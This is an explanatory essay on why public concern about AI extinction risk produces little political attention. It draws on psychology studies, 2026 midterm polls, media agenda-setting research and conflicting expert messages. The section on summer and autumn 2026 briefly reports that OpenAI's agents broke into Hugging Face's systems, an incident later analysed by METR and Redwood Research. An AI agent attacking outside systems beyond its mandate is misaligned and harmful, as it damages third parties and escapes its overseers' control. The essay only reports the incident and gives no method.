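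In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with human deaths. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Someone whose threshold for the city was 20%, and who counted only expected deaths, would set the threshold for extinction at 1 in 40,000, because extinction would kill eight billion people.

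Thinking about the city first made people more demanding of governments, but by much less than that. The median required likelihood fell from 20% to 9.5%. When the participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, the two groups hardly differed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, they averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

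This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because people can hold that governments owe more to those who are suffering now. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such views closely. Participants may also have doubted that spending more would achieve much. In another of the surveys, 92% agreed that humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk, but people may not value a slight reduction more than a hospital.

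Fear may also make people ignore probability. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. To avoid losing $20, the median offer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median offer was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect and warned that it could lead governments to spend heavily on frightening but unlikely dangers. The effect may be fragile. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, repeated a companion study about a kiss from a favourite film star and did not find the effect.

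The answers that Coleman and colleagues collected suggest that people consider probability when deciding how much priority to give extinction. In a survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years from any cause was 5%, but the median participant wanted a 30% chance before making it the top priority. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%. If fear of extinction worked like fear of the shock, the mere possibility would be enough to make people demand action, and a 1% risk would move them almost as much as a 50% one. Participants typed the survey percentages into a form, so their answers have all the weaknesses of the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey.

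Their priorities were less responsive than their stated rules. In a further experiment with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning expected value reasoning, which multiplies the likelihood of a disaster by the harm it would do. They practiced on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and about 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The training unexpectedly cut the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, yet the priority people gave to preventing it was almost the same in the trained group (−0.69) as in the untrained group (−0.68).

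If people based their priorities on their estimates, halving the estimate should have lowered the priority, unless the training also made the stakes seem larger and the two effects cancelled out. Coleman and colleagues think it plausible that people's priorities are relatively fixed. If so, it would be hard to change what people want done by giving them a more accurate estimate.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

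People who work on existential risk often care about it because extinction would be permanent. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this with three outcomes, which Schubert and colleagues adapted for an experiment: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everybody. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it. But is the step from no deaths to 80% worse than the step from 80% to 100%?

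With eight billion people alive, going from no disaster to one that kills 80% of people means 6.4 billion deaths. Going from there to extinction means another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths should find the first step worse. But extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, and Parfit thought this made the second step a much greater loss. Schubert and colleagues describe people who share his view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

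They asked 1,251 people in Britain and then 855 in the United States, using five versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third added a short reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors and their descendants would have a future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many of the people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

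| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, and survivors would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people thought first about the victims. When the victims were animals, or when nobody died immediately, more people noticed that something would be lost for good, although the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance. The reminder had an even stronger effect in both countries, which suggests that many participants had not thought about later generations. Similarly, when Coleman and colleagues showed people a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, participants strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain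 of those who die.

The first answers weren't necessarily wrong. A person can consistently believe that morality is about people who exist or will exist, and that nobody is harmed by never being born. The reminder was also one-sided, because it instructed participants to consider the future but didn't mention grief or suffering. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view, since those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold it. They describe this finding as only suggestive.

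People who warn about extinction differ sharply from their audience on this point. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. When such a person warns that AI could kill everyone and not merely most people, she probably thinks she has described a far worse danger, but most listeners will think of it as a somewhat larger version of the same disaster.

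### Doubling every four months

Another proposed mechanism is that people underestimate the speed of AI progress. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. About two thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

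Suppose some measure of what AI systems can do starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It reaches 8 after one year and $2^9 = 512$ after three. Someone who sees the first year's gain of 7 and expects the same gain every year will forecast $1 + 3 \times 7 = 22$ after three years, which is too low by a factor of about 23. At a gain of 7 a year, reaching 512 would take 73 years.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is among the better established of these mechanisms. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans saw the spread of the virus as closer to linear than it was, and that correcting this increased support for social distancing. Trippenbach and colleagues add that even highly educated people make the mistake, including those who know about it. They believe this is why *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself,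 strikes much of the public as unrealistic. They did not test that explanation, and readers could also find the scenario unrealistic because they doubt that the growth will continue. Assuming that exponential growth will continue can also mislead, since a quantity that doubled every four months would grow about a billion-fold in ten years, and most things reach a limit long before that.

The bias affects only how fast people expect AI to improve. One person could expect 22-fold growth and another 512-fold, and both could put the chance of extinction at 5%, because that chance also depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people and whether anyone could stop them. The person who expects slower growth will think there is more time to answer those questions. Specialists can have this bias too, as both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated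 AI progress.

### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues make the stronger claim that a message such as "everyone dies" triggers a psychological defence that leads most people to dismiss it. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their culture's values. In an early test, published in 1989, American judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had just written about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. Hundreds of studies followed, many of them small. In one pooled analysis, the typical effect was 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

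*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, repeated a standard 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with the original researchers' help, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The pooled estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

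Defenders of the theory can point out that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election. At least one of the original researchers said that they would not have run the study then. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect may still be real under some conditions, but want a convincing demonstration before anyone relies on it. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the data under many different assumptions, in which most versions counted against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* covers two further attempts to find an effect, this time on patriotism, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

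A second large project tests more directly the claim that people shut things out. According to the theory, people first suppress thoughts of death, and these thoughts return after a delay. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some students then immediately filled in incomplete words such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee", while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. Those who wrote about death produced more death-related words than those who wrote about dental pain, but only 0.17 more on average, out of a possible six. The students who did the word task immediately produced more of these words than those who first read about the hotel, which is the opposite of what initial suppression predicts.

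Neither project tested whether people dismiss warnings about AI. The claim could be true for other reasons, but its main scientific support is now weak. The high levels of concern in the 2026 polls don't support it much either. A defender could reply that people spend a few seconds telling a pollster they are concerned and then put the matter out of their minds. In support, Trippenbach and colleagues note that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low for years, and existential risk was also the weakest theme in their test of messages. But people may avoid searching for a topic because it bores them or they see nothing they could do about it.

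They also raise a counterexample that their account does not easily explain. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced both opinion and policy, although it kept reminding viewers of death. They reply that audiences could relate to the film because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That reply supports their separate claim that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, but not their claim that reminders of death put people off.

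Threats can also lead people to look for someone to blame. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs (2025)* links threatening information about genetically modified food (278 participants) and Japan's release of nuclear waste water (296 participants) to beliefs in plots by other groups. The tendencies to see intention behind events and to see patterns where there are none accounted for the link. Despite the paper's title, both threats are far smaller than extinction. If the same happens with AI, frightened people may be quicker to suspect AI companies or a rival country of a hidden plan.

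### People who already expect the end of the world

Much of the public already has beliefs about the end of the world when it hears a warning of extinction. Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire about these beliefs in six pilot studies and then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet calls such beliefs "surprisingly common across America". These beliefs helped predict how people judged five global risks, how much risk they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action.

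Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the kind of ending people expected was linked to whether they wanted to prevent a crisis or ignore it. The risks included unregulated AI. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. This could help explain why, in YouGov's 2023 poll, more Americans thought an act of God was likely to end humanity than were concerned about it.

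Two people who both tell a pollster that the world may end could therefore want opposite things from their government. The researchers only measured people's beliefs and reactions, so the study does not show that the beliefs caused the reactions. Someone who already finds global threats bearable may be drawn to a story with a happy ending.

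## Why does so much concern produce so little attention?

In The Argument's early-summer poll, 27% of voters called extinction by AI likely, but only 6% counted AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Researchers call an issue's rank among everything people care about its salience. People can be very concerned about an issue when a pollster raises it and still rank it low.

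By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, the share was about 5%. Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. Most voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

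The poll's headline overstates the result by claiming that these voters "don't care". A voter with three pressing worries has to leave one out of a top two, and people asked about political issues partly consider what politicians can fix. Some of the 27% may also have agreed with a suggestion they had never thought about. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares the situation to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

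### AI in the midterm elections

Between 1 and 19 October 2026, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important 11 issues were to their vote in the congressional elections of 3 November. The economy and healthcare came first, with 50% calling each extremely important, and climate change came last with 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that "AI and data centers" came tenth. It also cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which under 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

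Other polls make AI look much more important. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* covers an AP-NORC poll about priorities for the next Congress, and *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before the election. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports results from NBC's exit poll, and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports what the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found after the election.

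| Poll | What voters judged | Result for AI | Result for a leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | Their top two issues | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of each of 16 issues to their vote | 44% "very important" (11th) | Economy, 84% |
| Gallup, in Cato Institute | Importance of each of 11 issues to their vote | 10th | Economy and healthcare, 50% "extremely important" |
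| New York Times/Siena, in Cato Institute | The single most important issue | Under 1% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, in National Herald | Priorities for the next Congress | About 40% want new AI laws to be a high priority | Lower living costs, about 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* | Importance of limiting data centres | 42% "very important" or "most important" | Cost of living, the top issue for 48% |
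| NBC exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | Role of AI and data centres in their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | Not reported |
| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1% (last) | Not reported |

The results range from under 1% to 56%, mostly because AI scores lower when people have to choose between items than when they rate each one separately, as in YouGov's polls on the causes of extinction. Low shares are normal in questions that ask for one answer. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* mentions a Pew survey in which people answered in their own words, and government ethics ranked second, after the economy, with only 9%. By that standard, 6% in a top-two question is low but not negligible.

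People can hold opinions on issues that don't decide their vote, so asking them to rank issues is a better guide to their vote than asking them to rate each one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, whose party's president backs data centres. Their opposition was probably sincere, but other things mattered more to them.

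AI isn't the only feared cause of extinction that few people vote on. Americans worried more about nuclear weapons than about AI in YouGov's 2023 poll, but Pew's list of 16 election issues doesn't include nuclear war, though some voters may think of it as part of foreign policy. Giving AI risk little attention therefore doesn't prove that people disbelieve the warnings, because they seem to treat nuclear war, an older and better known danger, the same way.

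Politicians can also misjudge how much an issue matters to voters. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They were right about what would come first, but they may have underestimated how much voters would come to dislike data centres. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of such projects.

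These votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because voters complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would help technology companies collect information about them. Local laws and land use also affected the national count, as 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Still, some of the anger was about AI more broadly. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who were not angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

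### What puts an issue on people's minds?

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied how the news affects salience during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that people there used. The voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the media's, with a correlation of about 0.97. They called this influence agenda-setting. The news affects which issues people think about, though it may not change their opinions on those issues.

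Their correlation covered only a handful of broad issues in one town, and editors might have been following the voters' interests instead of shaping them. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested the direction of the effect in experiments published in 1982. They edited television news programmes and showed them to volunteers over several days. People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to consider defence a more important problem. Later research suggested that the news matters most for issues that people don't experience directly. Extinction risk from AI is such an issue, because people can learn of it only from others, whereas they see petrol prices for themselves.

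The amount of AI coverage therefore matters less than its subject. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. In an earlier study of 30 years of New York Times articles, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism about AI, though worries about losing control of it had recently grown. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and found that many warned of danger, but this theme covered much more than extinction.

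All three studies predate the events of 2026, so they don't show what share of that year's AI news was about extinction. But they suggest why heavy coverage of AI need not make people think about extinction. Someone who reads about a new chatbot on Monday, a data centre on Tuesday and a company's share price on Wednesday has been given no reason to think about human survival. When a warning does appear, it often comes from the same companies whose products fill the rest of the coverage.

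### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, specialists worry about a problem, but it gets little public attention. Then dramatic events alarm people about the problem, though they are confident that society can solve it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem replaces the first in the news. Finally, the problem enters a long period of lower attention with occasional revivals. Downs thought it would still get more attention then than it had at the start, partly because the organisations and policies created during the alarm would survive.

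He expected this to happen to problems that do not make most people suffer most of the time, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold an audience. Extinction by AI fits the first condition because nobody has suffered from it yet. It also fits the second, since many people use AI and a few companies hope to make fortunes from it. Whether it fits the third is less clear, because the idea of a machine escaping its makers is exciting, but a news programme cannot report it every night unless something new happens.

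Even a catastrophe that has already happened can lose people's attention. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem. By August 2026 the share was under 1%, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). The danger itself also changed over those 25 years, so forgetfulness can't explain all of the decline.

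Attention can also drop within months while opinions stay the same or harden. Butler, in *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living*, describes Marquette University Law School polls in which the share of Americans naming the war with Iran as their top concern fell from 24% in April 2026 to 10% in July. Yet in each poll since April, Americans were less positive about whether the United States had achieved its goals in the war. Likewise, a fall in attention to AI would not by itself show that people had stopped believing the warnings.

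Another explanation for fading attention is that people can only worry so much. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the "finite pool of worry". When one fear grows, others should shrink, even if the dangers behind them have not changed. Supporters pointed out that concern about climate change fell in the United States during the recession that began in 2008. But other events in those years, including a political fight over climate policy, may also have contributed to the drop.

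The Covid-19 pandemic was a better test because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020. If worry were finite, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply, and it didn't. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later compared worry with attention during the pandemic. They also found no sign that worrying about the virus made people worry less about the climate, but attention to climate change did fall. They proposed that people have a limited amount of attention, rather than a limited amount of worry.

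That fits the polls on AI better than a finite pool of worry does. Gazzetta's report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* covers Chapman University's April 2026 survey of American fears, in which 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, and 49.7% of it harming the economy. These ranked third and seventh among all the fears. In the same survey, 61.1% were afraid of corrupt officials and 58% of a new world war. A person can report all four fears, but a question about the top issue makes them choose one. Chapman had not asked specifically about AI before, so the rankings don't show that these fears had grown.

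### Summer and autumn 2026

A sudden, visible event can push an issue up the agenda despite this competition. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such focusing events, which he defined as sudden, relatively rare and harmful, and known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. One of his cases was the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which caused visible damage when groups already had proposals ready. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

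The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and unusual, but it met only part of this definition because the public learned of its significance in stages. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did not publish detailed accounts until 26 August. There was also nothing like an oil-covered beach to film, and most Americans had probably never heard of the company that was attacked.

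The September warnings followed more quickly. Early in the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger backed his warning with the estimate of more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed to slow, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

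Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day poll of 1,277 adults on 20 September, just over a week after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Of those polled, 55% considered slowing down AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

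But the 69% probably overstates how many people paid close attention. Respondents often exaggerate how much news they follow. Markus Prior compared Americans' claims about watching network television news with audience measurements and found that they overstated their viewing about threefold on average. And someone who did follow the story may have seen only one headline. The poll also found little change in attitudes. In September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the question was introduced in March, but the margin of error was three points, so the rise from August could be due to chance.

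It is harder to tell whether attention lasted until November, because the pollsters did not repeat the same salience question before and after the warnings. The Argument's 6% in June and the New York Times/Siena poll's under 1% in October look like a fall, but one poll allowed two answers and the other only one. The November results do show that many voters had AI on their minds in some form. The Cato Institute reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the same three states, 55% to 58% thought AI would hurt society. Because the question about their vote combined AI with data centres, the results do not show how many of these voters were thinking about Amodei's essay and how many about their electricity bills.

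Data centres seem to have had the visible, local presence that the attack on Hugging Face lacked. Nazzaro and Frazin call them one of the only tangible representations of AI development. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of respondents opposed a new data centre in their community. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked them. People who object to a loss of control over AI have no similar site that they can stand outside, hear and vote against.

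The social amplification of risk, a theory that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, helps to explain how a small or distant event can become a large public issue, or fail to. News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends, each of whom can strengthen or weaken the signal. The public's reaction can then have consequences, such as lawsuits, new rules or falling sales, that spread well beyond the people the original event harmed. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it imposed large costs on the whole industry.

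In 2026 several of these groups amplified the warnings at once. Company heads endorsed a slowdown, researchers resigned or published estimates, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon called for federal action. But the issue that reached the ballot was data centres, where campaigners and candidates had a concrete demand to make. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a fear of losing jobs to AI, as well as anger about energy prices and powerful technology companies. His group wants people to be concerned about AI, so he has a reason to read the votes this way.

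Kasperson's theory can be used after an incident to explain why it got a lot of attention or a little, since someone must have amplified or weakened it. The theory doesn't predict how large an AI incident would have to be to dominate an election, and the events of 2026 can't establish a threshold either. In Cygnal's poll a week after the election, AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes. Voters still had strong opinions about it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, Mills reports.

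Mid-November is too early to tell whether attention to the September warnings is fading or only giving way to an election. The Argument could test this by repeating its top-two question after the campaign, in December and later. If Downs is right, AI's share should fall unless something new happens, but remain above its level before 2023.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

If attention is limited, warnings of extinction could take it away from people whom AI is already harming. Many critics made this objection when the warnings became prominent in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the real problem for regulators. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that calling hypothetical extinction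 more important than present harms would divert resources and legislators' attention. Defenders replied that both concerns could coexist, but neither side offered much evidence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis later. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about harms it was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read headlines about its possible benefits. The participants then said how much various risks from AI worried them.

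Contrary to the critics' view, people who had just read headlines about catastrophe did not worry less about bias or lost jobs. They became more worried about catastrophe, but their worry about present harms stayed high. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

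The experiments had enough participants that they are unlikely to have missed a large effect. If each study split its participants evenly among the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a drop in worry as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed, and they might matter if they added up over years of coverage.

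But the participants saw a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards. The experiments can't show what happens when warnings of extinction dominate the news for months, or whether people who read them then click on fewer stories about discrimination. They also measured worry, which did not run out during the pandemic. The critics were mainly concerned about attention, and more about that of journalists, funders and legislators than the public's. An editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, so they have to leave some issues out, while someone filling in a questionnaire can express worry about all of them.

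Polls from 2026 also contradict a simple version of the objection, at least for the public. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% the year before. Both worries grew while warnings of extinction were becoming more prominent. They might have grown faster without those warnings, but there is no sign that the warnings reversed them.

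Governments and funders also kept addressing present harms after the first wave of warnings in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Extreme risks most clearly crowded out present harms at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extreme dangers and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they considered other international and national processes better suited to present harms.

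In the 2026 American elections, other AI issues got more attention than existential risk. The AI measures on the ballot were about data centers, candidates talked about power bills and jobs, and few voters were asked to decide anything about existential risk. Mills reports that at a discussion of the election results on 10 November, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but not with existential risk.

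## What happens when experts contradict one another?

In autumn 2026 Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi that talk of AI wiping out humanity had more to do with business strategy than with real danger. NDTV Profit (2026) reported his speech and listed other prominent people on both sides. Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of grave danger, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called such warnings "cheap" and "made up". The article did not report how many researchers hold each view.

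For decades, people have seen experts contradict one another in news about diet, cancer screening and the climate, and most of the research on how this affects the public comes from those subjects.

### Confusion and backlash

Rebekah Nagler, a communication researcher at the University of Minnesota, began by studying nutrition news. In an early study described by Newswise, people who had encountered more contradictory news about foods and vitamins were more confused about those topics. Confused people also had more doubts about nutrition guidelines and were slightly less likely to follow widely accepted health advice. Researchers call such general irritation with experts and their recommendations "backlash". *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* reports similar links in Britain, especially for contradictory information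 on television. But surveys like these cannot establish cause and effect, because people who already distrust dieticians may be quicker to notice when dieticians disagree.

In summer 2020, Nagler, Vogel and colleagues showed 2,716 American adults news stories and social media posts about six health topics, including mammograms and carbohydrates (*Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, 2021). They randomly assigned some people to versions in which the evidence or advice conflicted, and the rest to the same stories without the conflict. Everyone saw them twice within a month. At least a week later, the participants judged advertisements from real campaigns for eating fruit and vegetables, exercising and screening for bowel cancer, on which experts broadly agree. Those who had seen conflict resisted the advertisements more and thought less well of the behaviours. The University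 of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people’s receptivity to messages* (2021) reports that this happened largely through backlash against health recommendations and research in general.

The experiment measured what people thought of advertisements, and it is less clear that contradictory news changes what they do. Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, points out that surveys link contradictory messages to the rejection of unrelated advice, but experiments do not consistently find this effect. In her own experiment with 700 people, contradictory messages caused more confusion, backlash and negative feelings than neutral ones, but only marginally weakened people's intentions to follow new health advice. In a separate survey of 700, people who reported seeing more conflicting information were, if anything, more willing to follow recommendations. So there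 is fairly good evidence that contradiction confuses and annoys people, but mixed evidence that it leads them to ignore sound advice.

If people react to AI warnings as they do to health news, public disputes about extinction could make them less receptive to AI advice that no expert disputes, such as being suspicious when a relative's voice on the phone urgently asks for money. They could also lose interest in the subject, which is how people react to contradictory health news according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower people’s desire to share and seek health information*. Preparing people may help. In a 2022 experiment with 1,604 American adults, *Sustaining positive perceptions of science* tested three short messages about how scientific discovery works, which people read before they saw conflicting health information. All three encouraged a more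 positive view of science.

### When both arguments are strong

Contradiction can also cancel out a message that would have worked on its own. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed this in experiments published in 2007. One concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. A separate group of people first judged which arguments were persuasive. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the limits, and economic cost was a strong argument against them. Chong and Druckman also chose a weak argument for each side, then gave participants different combinations of these arguments.

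A single strong argument changed participants' opinions. When participants read a strong argument from each side, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. How strong an argument seemed mattered more than how often people read it. Repeating a weak argument did little to change opinions, and setting a weak argument against a strong one could backfire.

In later experiments, Chong and Druckman let days or weeks pass between the competing arguments. Most people then gave more weight to whichever they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the issue the first time tended to keep their original view. If this applies to AI, someone who reads Hubinger's warning in September and Ng's dismissal a month later may end up agreeing with Ng, whereas hearing both arguments in one broadcast might not have changed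 her view.

YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause in AI development is only a weak test of how disagreement among experts affects public opinion. Mentioning the technology leaders behind the proposal barely raised support, so their critics had little effect to cancel.

### Incompetence, bias or a hard question?

How much a dispute damages trust in experts probably depends on why people think the experts disagree. People who decide that one side is incompetent or dishonest have a reason to ignore that side, or both, but those who decide that the question is hard can keep trusting both and accept that nobody knows the answer.

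People often believe several explanations for expert disagreement at once. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, cite an earlier American survey about disputes over industrial health and safety risks. When offered incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge as reasons, 55% of respondents chose all three.

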